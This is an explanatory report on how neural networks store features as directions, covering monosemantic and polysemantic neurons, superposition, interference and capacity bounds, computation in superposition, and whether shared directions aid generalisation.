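# Monosemantic and shared feature directions in neural networks: when overlap helps and when it interferes

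## Features, directions and overlap

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which properties of the input those numbers represent, such as that the text is in French or that the picture contains a dog. These properties are called *features*. A layer can keep its features separate or store many of them in ways that overlap. Many researchers expect separate storage to make a network easier to explain and adjust, and overlapping storage to fit more features into the same number of neurons. They disagree about how large each benefit is and how far a network can have both.

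### Activations, neurons and features

A layer's *activations* are the numbers it produces for one input. A layer with m activations has *width* m, and its activations form a vector h in m-dimensional space. A *neuron* is one coordinate of that vector.

Single coordinates matter more in some layers than in others. Many layers apply a function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says these layers have a privileged basis, because the function treats the axes differently from all other directions. This somewhat encourages features to line up with the axes during training. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, have no privileged basis. An engineer could multiply them by an invertible matrix and reverse the change in the weights that follow,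 and the network would behave identically, so it makes little sense to ask what one coordinate of a word embedding means.

"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They decided against counting any function of the input, because that would include an arbitrary mixture of cat and car, and against counting only properties that people understand, because that would exclude a chemical regularity that a network found before any chemist did. The looser sense given above is adequate for most purposes, but it works less well for counting features, because nobody has a list of them.

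### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that networks store properties as directions comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" behaves like a gender direction that can be added to other word vectors.

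The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises this. Suppose a layer represents d features. Each has a value f_i on a given input, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a *feature direction* w_i, an arrow of length one in the space of activations. The hypothesis is that the activations are, at least approximately, the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d = Σ f_i w_i

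Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The feature itself may be a complicated function of the input, as whether a text is in French is of its letters. One reason to expect networks to store features along directions is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations. It can therefore pick out such a feature in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract.

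The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a large share of them simply assume the hypothesis to justify their tools. The strong version, that networks store every feature they use as a direction, has counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and months of the year in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version, that networks store some features as directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute, and success with one feature in one model does not guarantee success with other features or models.

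Whether a network appears to represent a feature linearly also depends on how the feature is defined. The survey describes a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a direction) had only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent when classifying them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. The network had stored the board state linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their colour.

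The formula does not fix the angles between feature directions, and the dispute over sharing is about these angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists disentanglement as a separate property, meaning that different feature directions are at right angles, so changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. The paper notes that disentanglement is rarely perfect in practice.

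### Reading a feature back

To recover a feature from the activations, the obvious method is to measure how far h points along that feature's direction. This means taking the inner product w_i·h, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Any operation that recovers a feature's value is a *readout*. Substituting the sum for h gives

w_i·h = Σ_j (w_i·w_j) f_j = (w_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

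and since w_i has length one, w_i·w_i = 1, so

w_i·h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

The f_i on the right is the *signal*, the value we want to read. The sum after it is the *interference*, which is what the other active features add to the readout because their directions are not perpendicular to w_i. The inner product w_i·w_j inside the sum is the *overlap* of the two directions. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones.

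Suppose the directions for "the text is in French" and "the text is about law" have an overlap of 0.3, and each feature has the value 1 when present. The French readout is then 1 for a French recipe, which is correct, but 0.3 for an English contract and 1.3 for a French contract. Both contracts read 0.3 too high because the law feature is present. The overlap is part of the network's geometry and stays the same for every text, whereas this interference depends on which features the text contains. Features that rarely occur can therefore overlap a lot and still rarely interfere.

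Many authors use "interference" for both the overlap between feature directions and the effect of that overlap on a particular input. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a non-zero inner product, but later use it for the summed term in the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the sum "cross-talk". In this report, "overlap" always means the geometry and "interference" always means the effect. The distinction matters because people who argue against sharing often show that overlap exists and then assume that it does damage.

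Overlapping features can still be read out without interference, because a readout need not point along w_i. If French and law were the only two features in a plane, a readout direction perpendicular to the law direction, scaled up slightly to compensate, would return the French value exactly on every input. This cannot work for every feature once features outnumber dimensions. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable when d is greater than m. As Shi and colleagues point out, the matrix of inner products between readout directions and feature directions then has rank at most m. It therefore cannot be the identity matrix, which perfect linear recovery of d independently varying features would require.

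### Three things that go by one name

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated properties, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, and no subtle quality that cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network harder to interpret because their meanings multiply. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

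The observation is older than that essay. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to 2016 work on "multifaceted" neurons, and neuroscientists have long known of a similar phenomenon, which they call mixed selectivity. But a multifaceted neuron is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which are two cases of one property.

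This distinction is harder to make in language, because one word can have several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores for polysemanticity to a dataset built around such words. In about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, the two inputs shared a word form, so the neuron may have been responding to the word itself. This figure covers only ambiguous words and cannot be applied to ordinary text, but it is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of raw counts of polysemantic neurons.

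A polysemantic neuron tells an observer about a coordinate. It leaves open whether any feature directions overlap, and an example in Shi and colleagues shows why. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, and store each feature on its own neuron, so that w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

w_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and w_2 = (−1, 1)/√2

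The first neuron now holds (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and the second holds (f_1 + f_2)/√2, so each responds to both features and is polysemantic. This happens only because the neuron axes no longer line up with the feature directions. The directions still have zero overlap, since w_1·w_2 = (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The readout w_1·h returns exactly f_1, and rotating back restores the original layer.

The rotation is harmless only if no ReLU follows it. When f_2 exceeds f_1, the first neuron's value is negative. A ReLU would set it to zero, and the readout of f_1 would be wrong. So whether the two layers are equivalent depends on what the network does next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

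Two features *share a direction* when their directions overlap, regardless of which neurons are involved. If w_1 and w_2 are identical, the layer stores only the sum f_1 + f_2, so a decoder cannot always tell which feature is active. For features that are either on or off, a sum of 1 could have come from either. If w_2 = −w_1, the features still lie on a single line, but one raises the activation along it and the other lowers it, so a decoder can tell them apart as long as they are not both active.

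*Superposition* is this recoverable kind of sharing. For a set of features to be in superposition, Prieto and colleagues require that every feature overlap with at least one other in the set, and that some decoder, possibly non-linear, recover each feature to within a chosen tolerance. They measure the error as squared error relative to how much the feature varies. The rotated pair doesn't meet the overlap condition, and the pair with identical directions doesn't meet the recovery condition.

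The meaning of "superposition" has shifted over the years. Olah and colleagues introduced the word into this line of work after noticing that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and then, in the next, spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Taken literally, spreading a feature across neurons also describes the rotated pair, although they suggested that the purpose was to save neurons. Elhage and colleagues defined superposition in terms of dimensions instead of neurons, as representing more features than the space has dimensions, with or without a privileged basis. They also trained small networks in which it demonstrably occurs. Prieto and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, in which features can overlap and be recoverable even when they don't outnumber the dimensions. Under this definition, having more features than dimensions is the usual reason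 for superposition but not a requirement.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Olah and colleagues took the scattered car feature as a sign that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, since the network had a clean car detector and then mixed it with other features. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by the network having more features than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

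Training starts from random weights, so some neuron happens to respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do, and training amplifies the difference. If the training objective also penalises total activation, that neuron tends to become the only one that stores the feature. Two unrelated features may start with the same strongest neuron. With m neurons, the chance of this is 1/m for any given pair, and d features form about d²/2 pairs, so roughly d²/(2m) pairs start with the same strongest neuron.

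In the toy network that Lecomte and colleagues trained, two features that collide on a neuron both stay there only if they push it in opposite directions. About half the colliding pairs push the same way, so each feature falsely raises the other's readout, and training drives one of them off the neuron. In the other half, each feature lowers the other's readout below zero, but a ReLU at the output removes the error, so training doesn't separate them. This leaves about d²/4m polysemantic neurons for d features and m neurons, a number that falls slowly as width increases. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons at a width of 256 and still 4 at a width of 4,096. The trained networks followed it closely across that range.

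The set-up favours the effect, because every training input contained exactly one feature, so the network never had to read two features from one neuron at once. Real text contains many features together, and training would presumably move features that often occur together onto different neurons. Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another possible cause, besides the penalty on activations. No one knows how many polysemantic neurons in large models arose by chance. Because some may have, building wider layers might not eliminate polysemanticity, and a shared neuron is not by itself evidence that sharing helps the network.

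### Three views of sharing

One view is that monosemantic features make a network easier to explain and control, because a person can name what each direction stores and change it without disturbing the others. Another is that sharing directions helps the network, which can hold more features in the same width and may generalise better as a result. A third is that the effect depends on the kind of overlap, which can harm a readout, leave it unchanged, or improve it when the overlapping features tend to occur together.

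## Why sharing lets a layer hold more features

A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m features if every feature has its own perpendicular direction. This is a tight limit for a language model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that such a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and fragments of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions, even before counting more abstract properties. Letting directions overlap removes the limit but causes interference. The efficiency argument is that features are usually sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, so interference between features that are rarely active together may do less harm than leaving features out.

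### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade in very small networks, using artificial data so that they knew what the features were. Each input is a list f of d feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, and then tries to rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training adjusts W and the offsets b to minimise the average of

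‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

The columns of W need not have length 1 here. A length near 1 means the network has kept the feature, and a length near 0 means it has dropped it. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied each feature's squared error by an "importance", so that errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

They then varied the sparsity and importance of the features and compared this network with one that had no ReLU. One set of runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important features, which it placed in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Runs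 with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

The ReLU matters because it can remove interference when exactly one feature is active, as is the case for most non-empty inputs once features are very sparse. The readouts for all other features should then be zero, but the active feature interferes with them. If the overlap is negative, the interference pushes the readout below zero and the ReLU removes the error. If the overlap is slightly positive, a negative offset b can push the readout below zero too, although it also lowers the readout when the feature is present. Most remaining errors come from inputs with two or more active features, which become rare faster than inputs with one as sparsity increases.

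In these experiments, a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is absent. To find out when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the chance that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting and plotted the results as a *phase diagram*, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. When features are active most of the time, the more important one takes the dimension and the other is not represented. When features are active rarely enough, the two share the dimension. The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement changes abruptly from one solution to another.

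The exact map of regimes depends on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues highlight a comment by Tom McGrath, published alongside the original paper, on the version without offsets. Using an exact calculation, McGrath found another regime, in which two important and frequently active features point the same way and the network stores only their sum.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case by hand for two independent features that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so its single activation is h = f₁ − f₂, and the network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

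| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing causes a mistake only when both features are on and cancel out, which gives an expected error of 2p². If the layer instead stores the first feature perfectly and always reads the second as 0, it is wrong whenever the second feature is on, so its expected error is p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing is better whenever 2p² is less than p, or when p is below 1/2.

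This threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature matter a tenth as much, dropping it gives an expected loss of 0.1p and sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below 1/11. A less important feature therefore has to be sparser before a network will represent it.

A network that drops a feature can do better than reading it as 0. It can always output the feature's mean, p, which lowers the expected squared error to p(1 − p). Sharing with the readouts above then has lower error only when p is below 1/3. But the shared readouts can improve too. When h is 0, both features might be on, so the best readout is slightly above 0, which a small positive offset inside the ReLU provides. When both methods use their best readouts, sharing again has lower error for every p below 1/2.

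The gain depends entirely on the readout being non-linear. One way to score a readout is R², the fraction of a feature's variance that it recovers. Each feature has variance p(1 − p) and an expected error of p² under the plain ReLU readout, so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

A nonlinear readout recovers about 0.95 of each feature's variance at p = 0.05, and this fraction approaches 1 as the features become sparser. A linear readout recovers only 1/2 however sparse they are, because f₁ and f₂ contribute equally to the variance of the activation h, and scaling or shifting h can't separate them. The best linear readouts therefore lose a total variance of p(1 − p) across the two features. Dropping one feature and guessing its mean loses the same amount, so sharing gains nothing here with linear readouts.

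Prieto and colleagues call features *non-linearly superposed* when a non-linear decoder can recover them to the chosen tolerance but no linear decoder can. A linear probe would score 0.5 on such a feature even though the network can decode it almost perfectly, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### Dividing up the dimensions

With more features, there are more ways to share dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and similar shapes, with each group perpendicular to the others. They suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model, and described some of it as seeming "too elegant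 to be true".

The share of a dimension that a feature gets is its *capacity*:

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself, so for directions of length one, the capacity is 1 / (1 + the sum of the squared overlaps with all the other features). A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Features in an opposite pair have 1/2 each, those in a triangle 2/3, those in a tetrahedron 3/4 and those in a pentagon 2/5. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, so sharing divides the dimensions among more features without increasing the total capacity. For example, the five features of the pentagon have 2/5 each, which adds up to exactly two dimensions.

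Shi and colleagues also describe a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) of when a feature should get a fraction of a dimension. In this model, the answer depends on the feature's kurtosis, which measures how much of its variance comes from rare large values. If the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance do best with a fraction of a dimension. If it is below 3, each feature should get a whole dimension or none. A feature that is on one time in twenty has a kurtosis of about 18, so sparse features are easily above the threshold. However, the threshold comes from the particular loss used in this model and may not hold elsewhere.

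There is also a minimum amount of overlap that a crowded layer cannot avoid. Put the inner products of all pairs of directions in a d × d table, with 1s down the diagonal because each direction has length one. The eigenvalues of this table add up to d, but at most m of them can be non-zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. Their squares then add up to at least d²/m, and so do the squared entries of the table. Taking away the d entries on the diagonal leaves

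Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

Five unit-length feature directions in two dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, counting each pair in both orders, and a regular pentagon achieves this minimum. For d features in m dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap per pair is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap can therefore be as small as about 1/64, even with millions of features.

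The error this overlap causes depends on the readout. Suppose the pentagon's five features are independent, with zero mean and variance 1, and the readouts are linear. Reading along the feature directions gives a total expected error of 7.5. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readouts reduce it to d − m, which is 3. A network that kept two features and dropped three would also have an error of 3, so sharing again gains nothing when features are dense and readouts are linear. Sharing helps in the toy model because the features are sparse and the ReLU removes most of the resulting interference.

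### Reading several features at once

The number of features active at once, k, often limits a layer more than the total number it stores, because every active feature adds interference to every readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how wide a layer must be for a fixed linear readout of each feature to be accurate to within a tolerance ε whenever at most k features are active.

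A layer can represent d features, of which at most k are active at once, with a width of about k² log d. If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k and active features have values between −1 and 1, the other active features can change any one feature's readout by at most ε. Randomly chosen directions almost always meet this condition once the width is around (k/ε)² log d. Because the required width grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if k and ε stay fixed. This is strong mathematical support for the idea that a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons.

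No other arrangement can do much better, because Garg and colleagues proved that the width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), even if the readouts point in different directions from the features. Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between readouts and features, which has rank at most m. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2k features must each disturb some single readout by more than ε/k. At least k of them push it in the same direction, so an input in which exactly those k are active pushes the readout's error above the tolerance.

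A decoder more elaborate than a linear readout can recover the features from a much narrower layer. Given h, it can search for the list of feature values that produces h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a standard method in *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With suitable feature directions, a width of about k log(d/k) is enough. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the necessary width, whereas with a linear readout it roughly quadruples it. But this search takes many steps, while a single network layer only computes weighted sums, adds an offset and applies a function such as a ReLU.

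Garg and colleagues show that adding the offset and the ReLU barely changes the linear result. The ReLU helped much more in the two-feature example, where it raised R² from 0.5 to about 0.95, because the two results use different standards. The toy network's loss is an average, so errors when both features are on add little to it, since that seldom happens. Garg and colleagues require the readout to work on every permitted input, including the least likely.

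Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analysed a less demanding standard, which requires only that, for any one set of k active features, readouts along randomly chosen feature directions are very likely to be accurate. A width of about k log d is then enough, even with a linear readout, because the interfering terms have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas in the worst case they all have the same sign and add up.

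The difference is large at realistic sizes. A tolerance of 0.5 is enough to tell whether an on-or-off feature is on. With that tolerance and a million features, 20 of them active at a time, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,060, assuming no noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every possible set of 20 needs about 88,000. These proofs show that both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. Only the smaller figure is within the range of real language models, so the case for sharing at this scale depends on tolerating occasional mistakes. Vompa's result also assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and there is no reason to expect this in a trained network.

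The amount of overlap does not reliably predict any of these costs. Garg and colleagues constructed a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet a linear readout still recovers every feature. They did this by adding the same large vector to every feature and choosing readouts nearly perpendicular to it. This requires long vectors. If features and readouts both have length one and the tolerance for readout error is small, different features must be close to perpendicular.

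### Width and loss in language models

If real networks share directions, their performance should improve with width in a characteristic way. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls smoothly as the model grows.

In a version of the toy model where some features occur more often than others, adjusting the training rule controlled how much the features shared directions. Shrinking all the weights at every step made the network drop its rarer features, while pulling every feature's vector towards length one made it keep them all.

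When the network shared little, nearly all of its loss came from the features it had dropped. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, for some α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the layer's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13 per cent of the loss. When the network kept every feature, its loss came from interference. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, so the loss did too, and doubling the width halved it. This held for several quite different patterns of feature frequency, except steep ones with α above about 1.5, where the loss fell even faster. At the same width, networks that shared more also had lower losses.

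Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of 1/m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

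The match is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that interference causes the loss. Tokens are the easiest features to count but probably not the most interesting, and Liu and colleagues did not measure overlap in the layers before the head, which is the last step of the network. Even random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so we can learn little about what training achieved from the geometry alone. The wider models in these families were also deeper, so the exponent combines the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth may shrink at a similar rate, but they did not test it. As Shi and colleagues note, a better test would change the interference or the feature statistics and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

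Liu and colleagues propose that training methods that encourage sharing could let small models match larger ones. They point to nGPT, which keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster, as a possible example. This is their interpretation, and they don't offer an experiment that isolates the effect of sharing.

### Narrow layers can still need many weights

All of these results measure efficiency by the number of activations. A network also has to store weights and do arithmetic, and a narrow layer doesn't necessarily reduce either. In the example with a million features and a width of 3,060, a matrix that reads out every feature has about 3 billion weights. If each feature had its own neuron, the network wouldn't need this matrix, but the layer would have a million neurons.

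Sharing lets a layer hold more features because sparse inputs don't need many distinguishable states. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes roughly 340 bits, so a layer of 3,060 neurons would have ample capacity even at one bit per activation. A layer with one neuron per feature can represent an enormous number of combinations that never occur. Sharing does not increase the information a layer can carry. If each activation lies between −R and R and the network can distinguish values δ apart, then m activations have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states, whatever the feature directions are.

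A real network would not decode all million features. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as it has neurons. If that layer is also narrow, it has to compute with the features while they still overlap, which is harder than storing them.

### Storing features and computing new ones

In an early example of neuron sharing, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature, using fewer hidden neurons than features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. The trained network instead shared neurons between features. Shi and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a neuron raises both the correct output and an unrelated one. Another neuron pushes the unrelated output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero.

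How many features a layer can hold depends on whether the network only stores them or also computes new ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute ANDs, new features that are on when two given features are both on. A layer needs only about log D dimensions to store D on-or-off features if a fixed number are active at a time. But to compute any requested list of D different ANDs, a network needs a width of at least about √(D log D), assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

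The same D outputs can come in D! different orders, and the weights must specify which one the network produces. That takes about D log D bits, however the network works, and a layer of width m has only m² weights to store them. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width of about √D log D when at most two input features are active.

A layer of width m can store a number of features exponential in m, but it can compute at most about m²/log m new ones. For a width of 1,000, that is about 100,000, ignoring constants, which is far fewer than the layer can store but about a hundred times as many as one feature per neuron would allow. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of that many features, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons.

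Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer that computes more features than it has neurons. It computes the AND of every pair of d inputs, with only a few inputs on at a time. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it an offset of −1, so that it responds when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a pair, they average all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes set off the same neurons, but sparsity keeps the resulting error small. If each input arrives on its own neuron, the necessary width grows only as the eighth power of log d. If the inputs already share directions, the layer must be wider, and its width grows roughly as √d.

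These growth rates describe behavior at very large d and can mislead at ordinary sizes. For a million inputs, the eighth power of log₂ d is about 25 billion neurons. Hänni and colleagues also chose the weights in their constructions, and training is not guaranteed to find them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a toy network on the all-pairs task, but it limits the number of neurons while leaving parameters plentiful, so it does not test how close training can come to Adler and Shavit's limit.

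Finding a computed feature in a network's activations does not prove that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues show that suitable random networks make every pairwise AND readable without training, with an error of about 1/√m. A probe that finds an AND may therefore have found only a by-product of random mixing.

### Can training find such computations?

Three papers on one toy problem show that an experiment can easily mislead on this point. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Their network had a lower loss than the obvious baseline, a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. It seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which they called *compressed computation*. They were cautious about attributing this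 to superposition, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than it should if the network were using superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up. A connection that carried the inputs around the neurons also mixed them slightly, which changed the task from producing ReLU(f) to producing ReLU(f) + Mf, where M is a matrix of small random mixing weights. The network was scoring well by fitting the mixing term, and when they removed that term, the advantage over the baseline disappeared. Shi and colleagues caution that some of these results come from single training runs, and that a hand-built solution based on the mixing alone did not fully match the trained network.

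Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the extra connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network handled 50 inputs and ignored the other 50, as the baseline does. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 imperfectly. The fourth power penalizes large errors far more heavily, so it favors spreading the error across all the inputs. Squaring gives about the same total for an error of 1 on 50 inputs as for an error of 0.71 on all 100, but with the fourth power the second total is about half the first.

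There is fairly good evidence that this network computes with shared neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, each input uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. The computation is approximate because the outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

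Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so this is largely researchers correcting their own result. The correction leaves the efficiency argument stronger for storage than for computation. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, squared error is enough to make a network store features in shared directions. In this computing task, the network trained on squared error computed only half the functions, and it learned to share only under a loss chosen to penalise leaving functions out. Language models train on cross-entropy instead, which rewards assigning a high probability to the correct next token, and these experiments don't show how much shared computation it encourages.

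## Whether sharing helps a network generalise

A network *generalises* when it performs well on inputs outside its training data. Fitting more features into the same width doesn't guarantee this, because a layer could use the extra room to store memorised examples. Many people nevertheless expect sharing to help generalisation, an expectation that predates current work on superposition. Hinton (1986) listed automatic generalisation to new situations as a virtue of *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, but acknowledged that certain models with one unit per item have some of the same virtues.

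The argument goes like this:

1. A network that represents its inputs with reused parts can handle combinations of those parts that it never met in training.
2. Overlapping feature directions are reused parts.
3. Therefore, overlap helps a network generalise.

The weak step in the argument that sharing helps a network generalise is the claim that overlapping directions are reused parts. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, distinguishes two meanings of "distributed". In *composition*, different inputs activate the same feature because they have a property in common. For example, a red circle and a red square both activate a feature for red. In *superposition*, features that may have nothing in common use overlapping directions because there are too few dimensions for every feature to have a direction orthogonal to the others. Both are ways of sharing, but only composition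 gives an obvious reason to expect generalisation.

### Three shapes and three colours

Olah illustrates the difference with coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe (1989). In a small version, each picture shows a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue, giving nine combinations. One possible layer has nine units, one for each combination. An alternative layer has six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a blue circle as w_blue + w_circle. The training data contain every combination except the blue triangle, and a neuron in the next layer has to learn to detect blue.

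In the nine-unit layer, this neuron must learn one weight for blue circles and another for blue squares. The blue-triangle unit is never active during training, so the data give the neuron no information about that weight. In the six-direction layer, the neuron learns to respond along w_blue, and this works for blue triangles as well. The activations h obey

h(blue triangle) = h(blue circle) + h(red triangle) − h(red circle)

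so a linear readout that gives 1, 0 and 0 on the three familiar pictures must give 1 on the new one. In fact, five well-chosen combinations are enough to fix a linear readout's value on the other four, because each value is the sum of a colour part and a shape part.

The six directions can each have their own neuron. Every neuron is then monosemantic and no directions overlap, but the layer still gets the full benefit of reusing them. Overlap can also occur without any reuse. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, so a layer could give each of the nine combinations its own arbitrary pattern. The pattern for a blue triangle would then have no particular relation to the other blue patterns, and a neuron that had learned to recognise those would classify it correctly only by chance.

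A layer can also reuse feature directions that overlap. Suppose the three colours point 120 degrees apart in one plane, and the three shapes do the same in a second plane perpendicular to it. Each picture has only one colour, so the readouts for the two absent colours are −1/2, which a ReLU sets to zero. This layer handles the blue triangle as well as the six-direction layer, using two fewer dimensions.

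| Layer | Dimensions | Directions overlap | Handles the unseen blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per combination | 9 | No | No |
| One perpendicular direction per colour and shape | 6 | No | Yes |
| An arbitrary pattern per combination | 4 | Yes | No |
| Colours in one plane, shapes in another | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends only on whether the layer reuses its parts. Overlap changes the number of dimensions.

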